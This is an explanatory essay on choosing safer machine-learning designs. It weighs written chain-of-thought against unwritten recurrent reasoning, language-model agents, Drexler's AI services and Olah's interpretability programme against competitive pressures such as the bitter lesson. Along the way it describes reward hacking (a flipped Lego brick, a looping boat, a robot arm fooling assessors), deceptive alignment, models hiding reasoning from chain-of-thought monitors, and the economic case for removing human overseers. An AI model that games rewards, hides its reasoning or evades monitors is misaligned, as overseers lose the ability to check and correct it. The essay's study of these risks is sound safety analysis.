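# Choosing Safer Research Directions in Machine Learning: The Argument and the Evidence

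## The argument and the terms it uses

Many open problems in machine learning have more than one workable solution, and some of those solutions may be riskier than others even when they perform equally well. If so, researchers can lower the risk from AI by choosing which solutions to develop. One such problem is how to let a language model work for longer on a hard question. Developers can have the model write its intermediate steps as text and read them back, or have it pass its internal numbers through the same layers again without writing. People can read the text, but nobody can yet read the numbers reliably. Developers face this choice now. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covered the worry that OpenAI has already used the second method.

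### Two ways to think for longer

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next word. It consists of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the result up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the rules for these transformations come from training and are not written by hand. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the model makes a mistake. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for outputs they want and penalise it for those they do not. For mathematics or programming, the reward can depend only on whether the answer is correct.

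A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of work it can do for each word it produces. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the largest current models probably have around 100 layers. The usual remedy is to have the model do part of the task, write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and continue. Researchers call the resulting text a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this process to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem.

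The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference a chain of thought makes with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. One model answered "sugar cube" without a chain of thought, then justified the answer line by line. Another used a chain of thought to work through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean.

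In the transformer, the arrangement of layers behind nearly all leading models, long reasoning has to pass through the text the model writes as it reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Inside a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer can send information back to an early layer only by writing a word, which the model then reads as input. Reasoning that takes more steps in sequence than the model has layers must therefore be at least partly written down. The paper warns that the written steps can look harmless while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays inside the model.

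The alternative is to send the output of a late layer straight back to an early one. This loop appeals to developers because the output is a list of thousands of numbers, which can carry more information than the few words the model would otherwise have to compress it into. The drawback is that an overseer who wants to know what the model is working on has only the numbers to look at.

Each of these two solutions is a design, meaning a particular way of solving an open problem in machine learning. A design can be an architecture, as here, a training method, or a way of assembling a system from several parts. A safer design carries less risk than its rivals at the same level of capability. The capability levels must match because weak systems are mostly safer than strong ones, and comparing a weak design with a strong one would show little more than that. The performance cost of a safer design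 is the capability, money or time developers give up by choosing it.

### The five premises

The argument for choosing among designs needs five things to be true of a given problem:

1. The problem has several workable designs.
2. Those designs differ in risk at equal capability.
3. Researchers can recognise the difference early.
4. The safer design can compete, and an early lead lasts.
5. Some researchers' choices change which design developers adopt.

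The argument also requires that the gain from a safer design exceed the harm from getting powerful systems sooner, because work on a safer design still makes AI more capable.

Steve Byrnes, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), made a similar argument in the forum thread *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff multipolar world*. He counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to artificial general intelligence, and thought more than one would probably work. He wrote that, ideally, people would find out which programme was most likely to have a safe result, then speed it up or slow the others down. Most researchers and funders do not choose their work that way. Byrnes thought they could start to if alignment researchers worked out which programmes were safer, persuaded other experts with arguments those experts could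 follow, and did both long before any programme was close to succeeding.

Byrnes emphasised timing most. Once somebody has published the code of a very powerful system, nobody will stop others from using and improving it. A programme that still needs decades of work and dozens of new insights is much easier to leave alone. But people also know less about a programme at that stage. Byrnes, for example, found only intuitive arguments on both sides of the question of whether anyone could safely control a general intelligence built from deep neural networks. The argument therefore depends on a period when the evidence is already good enough to act on and researchers have not yet committed to a programme. Whether such a period exists probably varies from problem to problem.

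On the first of the two halves of the premise about competition, Byrnes uses the term "alignment tax" for the extra time, money or computing power that the safe version of a task requires. This is a performance cost in the sense above. He thinks every developer might accept a tax of 1% more training time, but he is much less hopeful if the tax is a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing. The person who started the thread was more pessimistic, and thought it would be hard to get the management of a trillion-dollar company to accept even a 10% tax without a great deal of public pressure.

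The other half, that a lead lasts, matters because developers who switch freely to whatever performs best next year will not stay with a design that somebody helped along this year. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, lists ways in which a technology that arrives first can hold its position. It can attract investment before its rivals do, set the standard they must meet, gather users who draw in more users, and shape public attitudes and regulation. Sandberg also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, unless technological progress effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is obtainable. If the conjecture is right, no early choice lasts for ever. The argument still holds if the lead lasts through the years in which the riskier design would do the most damage, for instance until researchers have learned to read the numbers.

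### The expected gain

The premises and the cost condition fit into one formula:

**expected gain = (change in the probability that the safer design is adopted) × (difference in risk) − (cost of acceleration)**

The following numbers are invented to show how the parts combine. Suppose the riskier design has a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the safer design has a 6% chance, and developers have a 40% chance of adopting the safer one. The overall risk is then 0.40 × 6% + 0.60 × 10%, or 8.40%. If a research project raises the chance of adoption from 40% to 41%, the overall risk falls to 0.41 × 6% + 0.59 × 10%, or 8.36%. Before costs, the project has lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points. This matches the formula, which multiplies the one-point increase in adoption by the four-point difference in risk.

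A four-in-ten-thousand chance of averting a catastrophe would be a remarkable achievement for a small team, but the gain is easy to lose. If the project speeds up the whole field a little, and the lost time for safety work pushes the overall risk from 8.36% back to 8.40%, the gain is gone. That is a relative increase of about half of one percent, far too small to measure.

Mistakes about which design is safer also reduce the gain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers have a 60% chance of picking the safer design, and that the two risks are swapped if they pick wrongly. The expected difference in risk is then 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4, or 0.8 percentage points instead of 4, and the gain falls to 0.008 percentage points. At even odds the gain is zero, and the project uses resources without reducing expected risk. A modest ability to tell which design is safer is therefore worth something,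 but much less than the 4-point difference in risk suggests.

The two factors in the product are also connected. A safer design that performs much worse is harder to get adopted, so a large difference in risk may come with a small change in probability. The most promising problems are those where the safer design loses little or no performance.

### Origins of the idea

The idea behind the formula is older than the formula itself. Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, according to *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024). He defined it as trying to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His starting point was that bans are weak. When a technology has large commercial potential and many independent powers can develop it, somebody probably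 will, and with the worst technologies one breach of a ban may be enough to cause disaster. But people can influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biology, that meant getting vaccines, antibacterial drugs and sensors before new biological weapons.

Bostrom mostly treated superintelligence, an intellect far beyond a human's, as one item in this sequence, and he wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He allowed that it might matter whether superintelligence came through artificial intelligence or through uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. This exception is already about which route to take to a single capability.

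Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, introduced a version of the general strategy to the peer-reviewed literature on science policy. They write that the strategy is useful in practice only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives relative to other technologies, and they judge that both are sometimes possible. Applied to AI designs, these requirements are the premises about early recognition and researchers' influence.

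Zach Stein-Perlman applied the idea to AI designs in two questions on the forum LessWrong in 2023. He first asked which possible AI systems are relatively safe for a given level of capability. In a quick list, he favoured systems that keep people involved in decisions and systems that split a task into parts an overseer can understand. He also tentatively favoured systems that pass information straight through over systems that loop it, because looping systems have hidden states. This is the choice between written and unwritten reasoning, which newspapers began covering three years later.

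Stein-Perlman's follow-up question, *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted*, added the requirement that a path be competitive. This removed brain emulation, the route in Bostrom's exception, because Stein-Perlman thought it very unlikely to arrive before AI that engineers build from scratch. One remaining candidate was the language-model agent, a system that pursues a task by calling a language model repeatedly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had guessed that such agents would make the world safer at a given level of capability. Stein-Perlman advised developers to prioritize safe and competitive paths, and to favor publishing research on those paths over research on others. In a footnote he recalled the reasoning that if the unsafe path is ahead, people should speed up the safer one until it overtakes, and then even researchers who do not care about safety will switch.

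Stein-Perlman distinguished this from safety work that developers can add to many kinds of system. Sandberg's energy examples show the same distinction. Carbon capture modifies a fossil-fuel power station so that it emits less, while solar power replaces the station. A safer AI design is a substitute, like solar power, and does the same job with less risk. Solar power also shows that a substitute can start out uncompetitive and improve. Sandberg cites a 20% fall in the price of solar modules for every doubling of the total volume shipped. That improvement took a long time, though, and a developer choosing an architecture for next year's model does not have that long.

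A safeguard that works with every design reduces risk even if no one can influence which design developers choose. But few safeguards work with every design. Korbak and colleagues describe automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Developers can add such a monitor to an existing system only if the system writes its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues therefore suggest that developers weigh the loss of monitoring before adopting an architecture whose reasoning cannot be monitored, and explain the decision publicly if they release the model.

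### Four positions

Supporters of the argument hold that for at least some problems all five premises are true and the gain outweighs the harm from acceleration. Others think that developers choose designs for their performance, so researchers who prefer the safer one barely change the odds of its adoption. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, describes less readable reasoning as a source of commercial advantage. Sceptics about foresight expect that nobody can tell which design is safer until the field has already settled on one. Some people oppose advancing any design that makes AI more capable, because they expect the harm from acceleration to outweigh the benefit of a better design. A post from the research group AI Impacts comes close to this last position by arguing for slower development, but its author also thinks there is a good chance that AI's initial direction affects its long-term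 path, which the supporters' argument requires.

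## The case for advancing safer designs

In 2023 Paul Christiano encouraged a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities to publish more of its findings about language-model agents. Some people worried that publishing them would help developers build better agents. Christiano thought this would do less harm than they feared, because he considers such agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Supporters of other designs have made similar arguments about theirs.

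### Agents that work in readable steps

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a 2023 philosophy paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes how these agents work. Ordinary software built around a language model keeps the agent's goals, plans and observations in a few text files. The software sends the model a description of the situation along with the relevant lines from the files. The model replies with a plan, which the software stores and acts on. The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are all such agents. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day trying to win votes, and anyone can read his goals and plans in the files.

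Christiano compares two ways of reaching the same level of capability. A developer can build a better agent, by dividing the task more cleverly or supplying better tools, or can train a larger language model that does more of the work internally. He claims that, at a fixed level of capability, people are safer the more they rely on better agents instead of larger models. He does not claim that turning a given model into an agent makes it safer, since that would normally make it more capable and perhaps more dangerous. His claim also doesn't cover a developer who improves the agent and enlarges the model at the same time, because capability is no longer fixed.

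Christiano's argument begins with how people build these agents. Each call to the model does a job that a person can understand, such as summarising a document or deciding what to look up, and passes its results to the next call in a form people can follow. Someone who improves such an agent mostly learns how to divide up tasks and word instructions. He thinks this knowledge is of little use for systems that developers train as a single unit. If he is right, work on the safer design does little to help the riskier one, which matters to anyone hoping to change which of them is ahead.

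He expects this way of working to reduce reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measured goal in ways its designers did not want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who call the underlying problem reward misspecification, give two well-known examples. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the red brick over. Another program earned points for hitting targets along a boat race course, and it circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. In both cases the designers had to express their goal as a number and chose the wrong one. Designers can give a language agent the goal in words, such as "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos".

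In Christiano's version of the argument, the model chooses each step by predicting whether a person who understood the goal would rate it highly. He thought even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. He expected that agents could become as useful as a human worker before serious reward hacking appeared, a forecast that people can now check.

However, the language model inside the agent was also trained, and that training can go wrong in the same way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that a system rewarded for human approval learned to fool its assessors by holding a robot arm between the camera and the ball it was supposed to grasp. They also cite evidence that language models trained on approval tailor their answers to the user's likely views. Stating the agent's goal in English removes one place where designers can specify the wrong reward, but they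 can still specify the wrong one when training the model.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, because things that occur together in training may not occur together later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a program that learned to open chests with keys where there were many chests and few keys. When it was moved to a setting with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. They think a language agent would be unlikely to make this mistake, because someone could tell it that keys are for opening chests and it would plan to collect only as many as it needed. Similarly, if two features of a target, such as its colour and shape, always appear together in training, a person can tell the agent which one matters.

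Christiano also argues that better agents should reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. He thinks this risk depends on the complexity of the part that developers train as a single unit. If agents work better, developers can reach a given level of capability with weaker individual models, and a weaker model that passes its work through interfaces designed by people should carry less of this risk. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly suggest that the safest path to artificial general intelligence may be to give agents better memory and tools while leaving the underlying language model roughly as it is.

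They also consider what would happen if the model were much stronger and had developed its own goals. They are not very worried, because nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, and because it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. The first reason is weak because it depends on developers never training a model specifically to act as an agent, and a developer who wants a good agent has an obvious reason to train one that way.

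Finally, dividing a task gives people more places to intervene. An overseer can read a plan before the agent acts on it, correct one stage without retraining the rest, or have a separate model check the result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having an older, weaker model grade how dangerous each plan is and automatically stop the agent if a plan fails the check. They expect this to make it much easier to detect and disable an agent that is trying to gain power.

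All of these benefits depend on the steps remaining separate and understandable. A developer can keep the same loop of calls but train the whole system on final results in complicated environments, and the product would still be called a language-model agent. When a reader raised this, Christiano, the design's best-known supporter, said he was talking about better engineering around the model and doubted that training on final results would add much. He also guessed that readable reasoning alone would not stay competitive. His plan was to use it to get good answers and then train the model to produce those answers more directly, which would move some of the work back inside the model. This training would reward steps that an overseer approves, a method known as process-based training.

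### How large the benefit might be

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to put a number on the reduction in risk. They start from an estimate by Carlsmith, who broke the danger of losing control over artificial general intelligence into a chain of conditions. Given that such systems exist, he put the chances as follows:

- 40% that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly
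- 65% that some systems then meet inputs that lead them to seek power
- 40% that their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity
- 95% that this outcome is an existential catastrophe

The product of these is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower both 40% figures very substantially and the 65% figure moderately. If "very substantially" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means halving, the risk becomes 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.05%. If they instead mean halving and cutting by a quarter, the risk is 1.9%.

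The authors offer these numbers as illustrations, and they differ by a factor of nearly forty. The numbers also reflect both how safe the authors think language agents are and how confident they are that developers will adopt them, which the formula for expected gain treats separately. Suppose rival designs keep a 10% risk. Even if language agents carried no risk, the chance that developers choose them would have to be 81% to bring the overall risk down to 1.9%, and 99.5% to bring it down to 0.05%. Most of the fall in risk therefore depends on adoption, for which the authors have much less evidence.

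The estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse. Yum objected in 2024 that making AI systems easier to align could do more harm than good, because malicious actors would have better tools. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of a system. That is a fair reading of the paper, but anyone choosing between designs has to consider both misuse and loss of control.

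### Services in place of a single agent

Drexler (2019) proposed dividing AI into separate services several years before language-model agents became popular. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that a collection of these services could give people the same abilities as the kind of system many safety researchers feared at the time, a single agent that improves itself, gains general abilities and pursues its own goals in the world. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine. Some would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could keep gaining new abilities.

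Drexler expects bounded tasks to lower the risk that a system seeks power or resources for its own ends. He thinks that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less room it has to do something unexpected, because optimisation removes whatever does not help with the task, including any capacity to plan for power. Many people worry that harder optimisation has the opposite effect.

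The services model also separates the systems that develop AI from the products they make. A self-improving agent combines the two and changes itself. In the services model, developers collect data from many copies of a product, build a new version, test it and then release it. This lowers the risk that a system changes in ways nobody has examined.

Separate parts should also make deception easier to catch. Developers can isolate and test a component that predicts human approval, whereas the same component might give misleading results inside an agent with its own goals. They can also have one service propose a plan and a competing service look for faults in it. Drexler thinks designers can easily prevent the two from colluding, for instance by using components that cannot negotiate or adapt to each other.

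Drexler tries harder than the other authors to show that the safer design is also the one people will want. He argues that customers pay for tasks done well and gain little from having a single self-directed agent do all of them. Software engineers already divide large programs into parts with clear functions, because this makes the programs easier to build and maintain. He therefore presents the services model both as a description of where AI is going and as advice to stay on that path. He writes that developers are more likely to accept safety strategies that "align with, rather than impede, the momentum of AI development". However, he may overlook customers who want an agent precisely because it has no bounded task, such as someone who wants a machine to go out and make money with almost no supervision.

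He concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that anyone with access to powerful development services could use them to build the kind of agent he wants to avoid. He expects somebody to create artificial general intelligence unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. Services could also help people with bad intentions, and a group of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it. But he claims that the world would face these dangers with better tools and more experience.

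After large language models arrived, Drexler (2023) wrote in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. He added that developing powerful unitary agents "seems strictly riskier and more difficult" than developing equally capable systems from task-focused agents. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that compound systems with many components have become dominant.

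That gives some support to Drexler's forecast, but less to the safety argument. A system can have many components but rely on one general-purpose language model for the reasoning in most of them. Such a system has the structure he described but lacks the narrow, separately optimised parts that many of his safety claims depend on.

### Models that their designers understand

Language-model agents and AI services both leave the inside of the trained model mostly unexplained. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this, and compare it to understanding a person's reasons without being able to follow the neurons. Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, hoped to understand more of the model. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports his ideas, based on long discussions with him, and Olah called it a pretty accurate description.

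Olah's field is interpretability, the study of what a trained network has learned and how it computes its answers. Researchers can use it to audit a finished model and start again if they find something dangerous. Olah also hoped for what Hubinger calls deliberate design. Instead of mostly trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores best, researchers with good enough interpretability tools could find out why a model works and use that understanding to improve it. This lowers risk because a designer who knows why a system works is more likely to know when it will fail.

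He also expected a benefit from changing what researchers regard as normal. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise why a bigger bridge would be worrying. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis. Similarly, researchers who are used to understanding part of a model might become uneasy about the parts they don't understand.

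All of this requires that people can understand very large networks. Olah thought that with enough work they could turn a network into something like readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux operating-system kernel. He had found that stronger image-recognition models often contained clearer concepts than weaker ones. He guessed that this trend would continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay clear but become more alien to people. If so, deliberate design might work for the first very capable systems but fail for later ones.

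Olah also described a more radical option called microscope AI. Researchers would train a model to predict data, never let it act, and study its internals to learn about the world. This should lower the risk of harmful actions, because only people would act. But Olah agreed that microscope AI was unlikely to compete with agents, and he put more weight on auditing and deliberate design.

In February 2026, the AI company Goodfire revived the idea of deliberate design in a post by Thomas McGrath titled *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*. Goodfire calls current training "an expensive process of guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again. The same day, it announced that it was building a platform to give models richer feedback about what exactly to learn. As one would expect of a company that makes its money from interpretability,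 Goodfire holds that understanding models makes them both safer and more useful. Its enthusiasm is stronger evidence that investors see a product in deliberate design than that the approach already outperforms trial and error.

Using interpretability in training also carries a risk that Olah and his coauthors described in earlier work, which Hubinger quotes. If developers train a model to look right in their tools, it may learn to fool the tools, which would make them less reliable for auditing. Deliberate design avoids this if researchers use what they learn to choose a better architecture or better data, but the risk is much greater if they reward the model for how its internals look.

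### How a safer design could spread

Supporters argue that even developers who do not care about safety will switch to a safer design once it performs better, because its alignment tax is then negative. Stein-Perlman recalled this reasoning, and Hubinger made the same point in discussing Olah's ideas. Hubinger wrote that there are many possible routes to artificial general intelligence, and that if research can make the fastest one safer, the world is better off even if everyone takes it without thinking about safety.

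Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give four reasons to expect this for language agents. They think the agents are more capable than rival architectures, and point to Voyager, an agent that completed tasks in the game Minecraft. They also think the agents are easier to use, since people can instruct them in ordinary language. Their other two reasons are that governments, companies and consumers prefer systems they can understand, and that the safety benefits will attract investment. The first two reasons would motivate even a developer who is indifferent to safety. The preference for understandable systems might too, if customers pay for it, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite no evidence that they do. The last reason depends on investors already caring about safety.

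Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also admit that language agents may do badly at tasks that require practical skill or experimentation. If systems trained by reinforcement learning do better, funding will go to them instead. A commenter on the forum version of their argument pointed out that Christiano, in earlier work on a similar scheme, had worried about attacks on the underlying model and had proposed protections with significant drawbacks. Language agents with such protections might lose some of the advantage that was supposed to get them widely adopted.

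A safer design also has to stay safe after developers adopt it. A developer who chose language-model agents for their performance will remove the readable steps if the agent works better without them. The claim is therefore strongest where the feature that reduces risk is also what makes the system perform well. Drexler's separate components are a plausible example, because the divisions that let people test a part also let engineers reuse it. Deliberate design would be another if understanding a model turned out to be the best way to improve it.

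How well the safer design performs also affects whether a researcher's contribution matters. Suppose a project can improve that design by 5%. If the design is 30% behind its rival, developers will probably still choose the rival, and if it is already 30% ahead, they will choose it without the project. The project changes the outcome only when the designs are close in performance, or when it starts a longer run of improvements that eventually closes the gap. Christiano thought extra help would already add little to language-model agents. He strongly discouraged people from speeding them up for the sake of safety, because ordinary capabilities researchers were looking for the same improvements. He tentatively guessed, though, that better agents were good on balance, even allowing for the harm from acceleration.

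### Which premises the authors defend

The table compares these arguments with the five premises, with the premise about competition split into its two halves.

| Premise | Christiano | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Drexler | Olah, as reported by Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several designs work | Argues briefly | Argue | Argues at length | Leaves open |
| The designs differ in risk | Argues | Argue | Argues | Argues |
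| Researchers can tell early | Mostly assumes | Assume | Mostly assumes | Mostly assumes |
| The safer design can compete | Argues in part | Argue | Argues at length | Leaves open |
| An early lead lasts | Does not argue | Do not argue | Does not argue | Does not argue |
| Researchers' choices matter | Doubts, for agents | Assert | Mostly assumes | Argues, with a plan |

Christiano offers the most evidence on whether researchers can identify safer designs early. He described systems much like language-model agents in 2015 and 2016, and by 2023 he thought events were making them look more likely to be central. This supports his foresight about which designs would matter. It is weaker evidence about which would be safe, because the agents of 2023 were too weak to test most of his claims about deception and control. Drexler says that people need to better understand what makes AI dangerous before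 they can know how far the safe region extends.

Olah had the most specific plan for changing what researchers do. He thought interpretability could attract people who lacked the computing power to train the largest models, because many discoveries in the field were still easy to make. But machine-learning researchers built their careers on papers that set new records on benchmarks. Olah therefore helped found *Distill*, a journal that published explanations and visualisations and gave researchers a form of academic credit for them. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated networks that nobody had designed.

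Olah accepted that successful deliberate design would speed up AI. He thought this drawback and the main benefit would come together, because both depend on whether understanding a model is a better way to improve it than automated search. If it is not, deliberate design would neither speed up the field nor change it, though the tools would still be useful for auditing. Olah bet that the benefit would outweigh the drawback. At the time, he saw a big gap between deliberate design and competing approaches, and he expected interpretability to improve safety well before it made models more capable.

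## The case that performance decides which design is adopted

One objection to promoting a safer design is that competition pushes all AI developers towards the design that performs best, regardless of what careful researchers prefer. If so, researchers who promote the safer design are wasting their time, because the change in the probability of adoption in the formula for expected gain would be close to zero.

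### The bitter lesson

Olah's plan for deliberate design could work only if understanding models was a better way to improve them than automated search. The history of AI gives some reason to expect the opposite. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation have done far better than methods that build in human knowledge.

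Most chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Twenty years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves also outperformed programs built on human understanding of the game. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods based on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, then abandoned them for neural networks that learn their own.

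Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if the amount of computation they have will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. This helps at first, but it makes a method more complicated and harder to scale. As computation gets cheaper, the method's progress levels off and a simpler method overtakes it.

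The advantage can be short-lived. As an invented example, suppose a hand-designed method matches a general method that uses five times as much computing power, and the price of computing halves every two years. On the same budget, the general method needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, halvings to catch up, which takes about 4.6 years. This assumes that the hand-designed method gains nothing from cheaper computing. If both gained equally, the lead would last, so the argument depends on Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge stops producing gains.

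A language-model agent whose designers decide how to divide up each task could be overtaken in the same way, because the division reflects their idea of how a person should do the job. A developer with more computing power could reward the whole system for finished work and let training find its own division, which people might not be able to follow. Christiano partly agrees. He expects the bitter lesson to apply strongly to systems that developers train as a single unit. But if so, developers have a reason to drop his preferred design once training on whole tasks works well enough.

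Sutton's lesson counts less against a chain of thought, because written reasoning is itself a way of using more computation. A model can write ten steps or ten thousand, and nobody has to design them in advance. Some built-in structure also remains in his own examples. Modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same feature detector across the whole image. His examples mostly come from fields where everyone agreed on the score, such as games won or words recognised. They are good evidence about which methods eventually score highest, but a supporter of safer designs needs only a design that stays close to the best for some years.

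### From tools to agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the related argument that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs. A tool AI answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, as Google Maps suggests a route to a driver. An agent AI takes the actions itself. Holden Karnofsky had argued that a very capable tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, but Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one to expect agents to prevail anyway.

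The economic reason is that people slow a system down, and removing them increases its speed more as the software gets faster. Suppose a human overseer takes up half the time that a trading system needs for each decision. With the overseer in place, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. If the software becomes ten times faster, a decision takes 0.50 + 0.05, or 0.55, of the original time with the overseer and 0.05 without, so removing the overseer makes the system eleven times faster. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, removing the overseer makes the system about a hundred times faster.

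Overseers can also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where people play with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players did well by picking among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also gives the economic reason and attributes the companies' interest in agents to business sense and user demand.

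Gwern's technical reason is that systems which choose their own actions also become better at answering questions. For example, a program might have to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If it is given labels for random points, it needs on the order of a thousand to locate the change to within a thousandth of the line. If it can choose each point, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs about ten. The Go program AlphaGo shows a similar benefit on a larger scale. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

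*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can decline to act, so it should do no worse where actions are useless and better where they help. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Gwern also admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

If only the economic reason is true, a company that still requires human approval loses speed and money, but its system can be as intelligent as its rivals'. If the technical reason is also true, its system may be less intelligent too.

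However, Gwern counts many things as actions, and most would not worry an overseer. Examples include a network deciding which part of an image to examine and a program picking its own training examples. A developer can have the benefits of these actions and still require a person to approve every payment or email. The technical reason is more of a threat to readability, because Gwern's examples also include networks that decide how long to keep computing on a hard input, and they can do this without writing anything down.

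The computer scientist Boaz Barak also disputes the technical reason. He accepts that companies will build agents and people will find them useful, but he thinks training on fixed data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. If so, a very large model that is not an agent would do most of the intellectual work, even inside a system that acts. Gwern replied that language models already imitate agents because they learn from text written by people pursuing goals. In June 2020, someone needed only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous.

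### A prediction about training

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the reader who objected to Christiano in 2023 that developers might train whole agents on final results. He thought this end-to-end training was the fastest way to better agents, and he had seen almost no tasks where splitting the work among separate calls to a model beat a well-written prompt. He expected end-to-end training to move planning inside the model and make the written chain of thought a less faithful record of its reasoning. He considered it "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone hoping to align it.

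Christiano expected the readable parts to become more important. He offered to bet that chain of thought and tool use would increase their advantage over immediate answers, and he gave a 50% chance that splitting up tasks would help about as much as chain of thought did. He expected models trained end to end to be only marginally better, and he thought even they would keep using steps that at least looked understandable.

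Habryka was right about the training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model that was trained by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without grading the reasoning in between. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, which is more than a marginal gain. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that OpenAI trained end to end on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats rewards for final answers as a regular part of training. Developers publish few details about their newest models, but they are clearly moving toward this kind of training.

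Christiano was more accurate about readability. DeepSeek's training made the model write more reasoning, but the text sometimes mixed languages. The company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks. DeepSeek accepted the drop in performance because people prefer text they can read.

Splitting up tasks has also helped. Anthropic, in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), reported that a model that handed parts of a question to several others beat a single model by about 90% on an internal test. But Anthropic thought the system worked mainly because it used more computation on each question, as Sutton would expect. The lead model also decided how to divide the work, which Christiano originally expected people to do.

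A later commenter in the same discussion thought the evidence had largely refuted Habryka's prediction about internal reasoning, because transformers were still poor at combining several facts without writing out the steps. Habryka answered that models get most questions right without visible reasoning and need to write only for the hardest ones. The commenter's claim applied only while transformers remained the dominant architecture. Recurrent depth, the looping method that OpenAI has reportedly used in Astra, would let models reason for longer without writing.

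One participant in the discussion cited Voyager, the Minecraft agent, as proof that good software around a model can matter a great deal. He agreed that end-to-end training could produce something better, but he expected people to assemble a passable agent by hand first because such training is expensive. Habryka suspected that this mostly reflected who had access to the models. Outside developers build around a company's model because they can't retrain it, whereas OpenAI could train the behaviour in. If so, the popularity of readable agents among outside developers is weak evidence about what the leading companies will choose.

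### Simultaneous discovery

Even where several designs could win, a single researcher may have little influence over the result, because someone else is often about to make the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), drew on a study of 264 discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently. In 179 cases there were exactly two discoverers. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because the others stopped work when they saw the result in print. Because the study covered only multiple discoveries, it cannot show how rare single ones are, so his larger claim depends more on the argument about abandoned work than on the count.

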